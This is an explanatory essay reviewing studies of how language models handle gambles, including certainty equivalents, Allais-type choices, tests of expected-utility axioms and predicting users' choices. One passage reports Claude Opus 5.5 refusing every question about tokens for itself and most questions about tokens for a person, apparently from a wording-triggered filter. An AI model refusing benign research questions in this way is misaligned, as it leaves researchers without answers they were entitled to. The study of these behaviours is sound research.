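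The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5. It prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens, and if it breaks the tie at 10 by taking the sure amount, its switching point falls halfway between 9 and 10. OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions moved toward neutrality less steadily. The smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 7.06, below the 8.97 of its GPT-4 counterpart, but every GPT-5.6 model was within half a token of neutrality.

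*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models from several companies. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two others took the gamble in at least 94% of trials when its average payoff was higher than that of the sure option, and in at most 10% when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the averages less closely, taking the better gamble 83.5% of the time. When the averages were equal, most models preferred the sure option.

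Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models score closer to neutral because they more often choose by calculating expected value. Early GPT models also scored closer to neutral when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together. Both conditions make the calculation easier.

Older models usually calculated the expected value in their written reasoning too, which complicates this explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often gave the story around the gamble more weight than the calculation. Among answers that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Newer models seem to rely more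 on the calculation, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it chose as it did.

The trend has exceptions. On purely numerical gambles, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors. Large sums also made most of the leading models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with equal chances of paying 50% or 150% of an average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing to avoid the smallest gamble and about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the largest. That share rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

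This is consistent with expected utility theory. The square-root agent described earlier would give up 6.7% at every scale, and an agent with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4%. A utility function that gradually shifted from one shape towards the other would therefore produce figures much like those for Opus 5. But a developer who tests a model on $1,000 gambles may learn little about how it would handle a client's retirement savings.

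### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

In another version of the token test, Mikaelson and colleagues varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person, they asked the model to estimate what that person would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models:

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
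| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |

The last three models' estimates are plausible and apparently assume that people are cautious. On the probability-weighting curve used earlier for the invented client, a 50% chance of 20 tokens is worth about 8.4 tokens to someone who values every token equally. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the person as risk-neutral, which most people are not.

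Opus 5 stood out more clearly when the gambles came with realistic stories. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen stories, while most models stayed near risk-neutral. In one story, the manager of a teachers' pension fund must choose between a certain annual return and a fund with equal chances of returning 12% and 2%. Opus 5 chose a certain 6% over the fund, while noting that the fund returned 7% on average. It gave two reasons: pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good, and the manager had a duty to be prudent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this story.

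In another story, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept a gamble with equal chances of making 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, explaining that it did not value making decisions independently for its own sake. This is hardly evidence of risk aversion, because an agent that sees no benefit in more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, whatever its attitude to risk.

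Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how much each model's answers varied when they repeated or reworded a question. A higher score means a less stable model. On repeated questions, Opus 5 scored 0.312 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 all scored below 0.04. These scores contradict a sentence in the paper that describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models". Showing Opus 5 the sure amounts together instead of one at a time could move its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens.

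The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person. In the story about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Such a large effect of the order of the options suggests that the wording triggered a safety filter. A model that refuses has not chosen the sure amount, though Mikaelson and colleagues call the refusals more extreme risk aversion. They left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis, so its attitude to these gambles remains unclear.

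### What a coin flip leaves out

None of these results shows whether a model has the Allais pattern, because every gamble in the study offers a 50% chance of each outcome. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 fits an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the number of tokens raised to the power of about 0.71. An agent that values all tokens equally and weights each probability p by the average of p and p² fits nearly as well, with a certainty equivalent of 7.5. Only the second agent would make Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices.

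Even a perfectly neutral score doesn't establish that a model always ranks gambles by average payoff, which would lead it to choose 1B and 2B. If the model values all tokens equally, the score shows that it gives a 50% chance half the weight of certainty, but it could still give extra weight to the step from 99% to 100%. To find out whether GPT-5.6 always ranks gambles by average payoff, someone would have to ask it about gambles with other probabilities.

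### Tests of the axioms

Direct tests of Allais's paired problems on models from 2025 and 2026 are very hard to find. The nearest substitute is *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scores each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfy them. For independence, the model must keep the same preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with a third. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that did not.

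Some of the tasks give the model a clear goal. If that goal is to make as much money as possible, the task is a much weaker test of independence, because the model only has to compare average payoffs, and ranking gambles by average payoff always satisfies independence. A person who usually makes Allais-type choices could pass the same test by following the instruction. A high score would show that the model can do the arithmetic, but not how it would choose for a client who had not asked it to maximize the average payoff.

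An overall percentage can also hide the pattern. If one question in twenty were structured like Allais's problems, a model could violate independence in all of them and still score 95%.

Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning models maximised expected gains even when nobody told them to. They estimated how Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, weighted probabilities and found a nearly straight line. A rule such as Buchak's needs a curve to produce the Allais choices, so this is some reason to think that the model would not make them.

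However, prompting easily changed this linear weighting of probabilities. When told to feel afraid, the model underweighted even high probabilities, which makes certainty especially attractive. A developer who gave an AI financial adviser an anxious personality might therefore introduce the Allais pattern into a model that otherwise lacked it.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, for example a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning. This result need not contradict Mikaelson and colleagues, who also found that models were cautious about investments and that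 early GPT models became more cautious when they had to answer immediately.

Buchanan and Foster's models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that is easy to confuse with vNM independence. Under this axiom, adding a third option to a menu should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. In the experiment, adding a plainly worse investment sometimes changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original investments to the other. Allais's problems never add an option, so a model could violate either axiom while satisfying the other.

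Two papers from 2025 are more suggestive about vNM independence, though they concern older models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped how Google's Gemma-2-9B ranked gambles over three prizes, the kind Allais used. If we plot such gambles in a triangle with one prize at each corner, independence implies that lines joining equally good gambles are straight and parallel. The model's preferences fitted neither expected utility theory nor the later version of prospect theory. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that, in a task with coloured boxes, every model it studied distorted probabilities more than people did. Some models were more risk-averse than people, and others were risk-seeking. Models of that generation may well have violated independence, though not necessarily in the way people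 do.

### Reports of human-like choices

The trend that Mikaelson and colleagues found reverses an earlier one. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models released between 2022 and 2024 on published psychology questions. On the six questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 mostly answered as people do on one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is partly responsible.

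The exception was the question about probability weighting, which Bini and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, four leading models, 100 times each. None ever gave the pair of answers that people usually give. Even the models that otherwise seemed most human may therefore have lacked the probability weighting that produces the Allais pattern in people.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found human-like effects of wording in GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Payne wrote new stories with three options of equal average value. In one about a championship game, the models chose the safest play 89% of the time when the score was tied and the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, and it disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice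 in purely mathematical form.

Because the options had equal average payoffs, a model that ranked them by average payoff would have been indifferent between them, and the wording could have determined its choice. Payne's results are therefore compatible with a trend towards risk neutrality. The championship result may not be a bias, since a team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left has little to lose by taking risks.

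Shumiao Ouyang and co-authors have linked alignment training, which aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless, to greater risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues cite this work and suggest that such training may be one reason leading models become more cautious as the stakes rise. They also suggest that the models may be copying people, who do the same. A model can be risk-averse, or become more so as the stakes rise, without making Allais-type choices.

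### Whether a textbook problem can reveal a disposition

Allais's original problems have appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, along with the usual answers, so a model's training data almost certainly includes them. The model might answer 1A and 2B because the data gives those as the usual human choices, or 1B and 2B because the data describes the problems as a trap. Researchers could learn little from either answer about how the model would choose between unfamiliar gambles.

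In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) show that models readily copy what they read about people. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 scientific reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weight losses more heavily than equal gains. One report estimated the weight of losses at 1.96 times that of gains, another at 1.31 times and a third at 1.07 times. They then asked the models to accept or reject a series of coin flips. The models' choices were more loss-averse when the report gave a higher estimate, even though the reports described loss aversion as a bias.

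In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who cared only about value would make that choice, so it doesn't show which currency people like, but the models still tended to favour Tenits afterwards. In these experiments the information was in the prompt, whereas a textbook would influence a model through its training, so they show only that memorised reports could have a similar effect.

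Researchers can reduce the problem by changing the test, which is why Payne wrote new stories. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St Petersburg game, a series of coin tosses with an infinite average payoff that people will pay only a modest sum to play. A model could have learned that a modest bid is the normal answer, so the paper changes the game's structure to see whether the bids still make sense.

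A similar check is possible for Allais's problems, because people tend to show the reverse of the usual pattern in some versions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used one such version in an experiment on people. The first choice is between a sure sum and a 50% chance of a larger one, and the second halves both chances. A model that had memorised the textbook answer would take the sure sum first and the larger prize second. A model with a typically human attitude would more often do the opposite, and one that ranked gambles by average payoff would choose consistently. Researchers would need to ask the two questions in separate conversations so that the model could not adjust one answer to match the other.

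A memorised answer can still matter in practice, because a client who describes her choice in the words of a textbook may get the textbook answer as advice. But few decisions about pensions or insurance resemble textbook problems, so a developer would learn more from testing the model on gambles similar to those it will handle in use.

### Consistent models, inconsistent users

A model that always chose the option with the higher average payoff would take the riskier option in all four of the Kahneman and Tversky problems described earlier. Most respondents made the same choice in the second problem of each pair, but only about one in five did in the first. Such a model satisfies the axioms, as Yudkowsky would want, but Savage would have had no reason to prefer it to a model that always took the safer option.

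To choose as its user would, an AI system must be able to set aside its own ranking of gambles. Ellis and Huang had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to predict 13 further choices by each person. It was right 65% of the time when given no information about the person, 71% when given the instructions and 74% when given the earlier choices. A simple expected-utility model fitted to the same earlier choices did about as well, at 75%.

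The predictions were worst for people with Allais-type choices. The earlier choices included common-ratio and common-consequence problems, in which a person could violate independence up to four times, in either direction. The agent's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points per violation when it had the person's choices and by 4.1 points when it had the instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences that are harder to put into words. Some may have answered carelessly, which would produce violations and also make their later choices harder to predict.

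A developer could let users decide how to inform the agent, but users may not choose well. Among people for whom one method worked better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. The choice of model also matters. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

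Opus 5's reply about the pension fund fits the view that outcomes should be described more fully. Judged by the percentages alone, it gave up average return for safety. But it may have been maximising expected utility if the outcomes include the harm of a shortfall and the manager's duty to the teachers.

The trend is less welcome to anyone who wants an AI system to be cautious when it gambles for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol remained risk-neutral even when its tokens would determine how much computing power it received, so a developer who wanted the risk-averse system that Forethought proposes would have to train for risk aversion. Opus 5 became more cautious in the same test. Both models were answering questions about imaginary gambles, and Mikaelson and colleagues have not yet tested whether the answers predict what a model does when it can take real risks.
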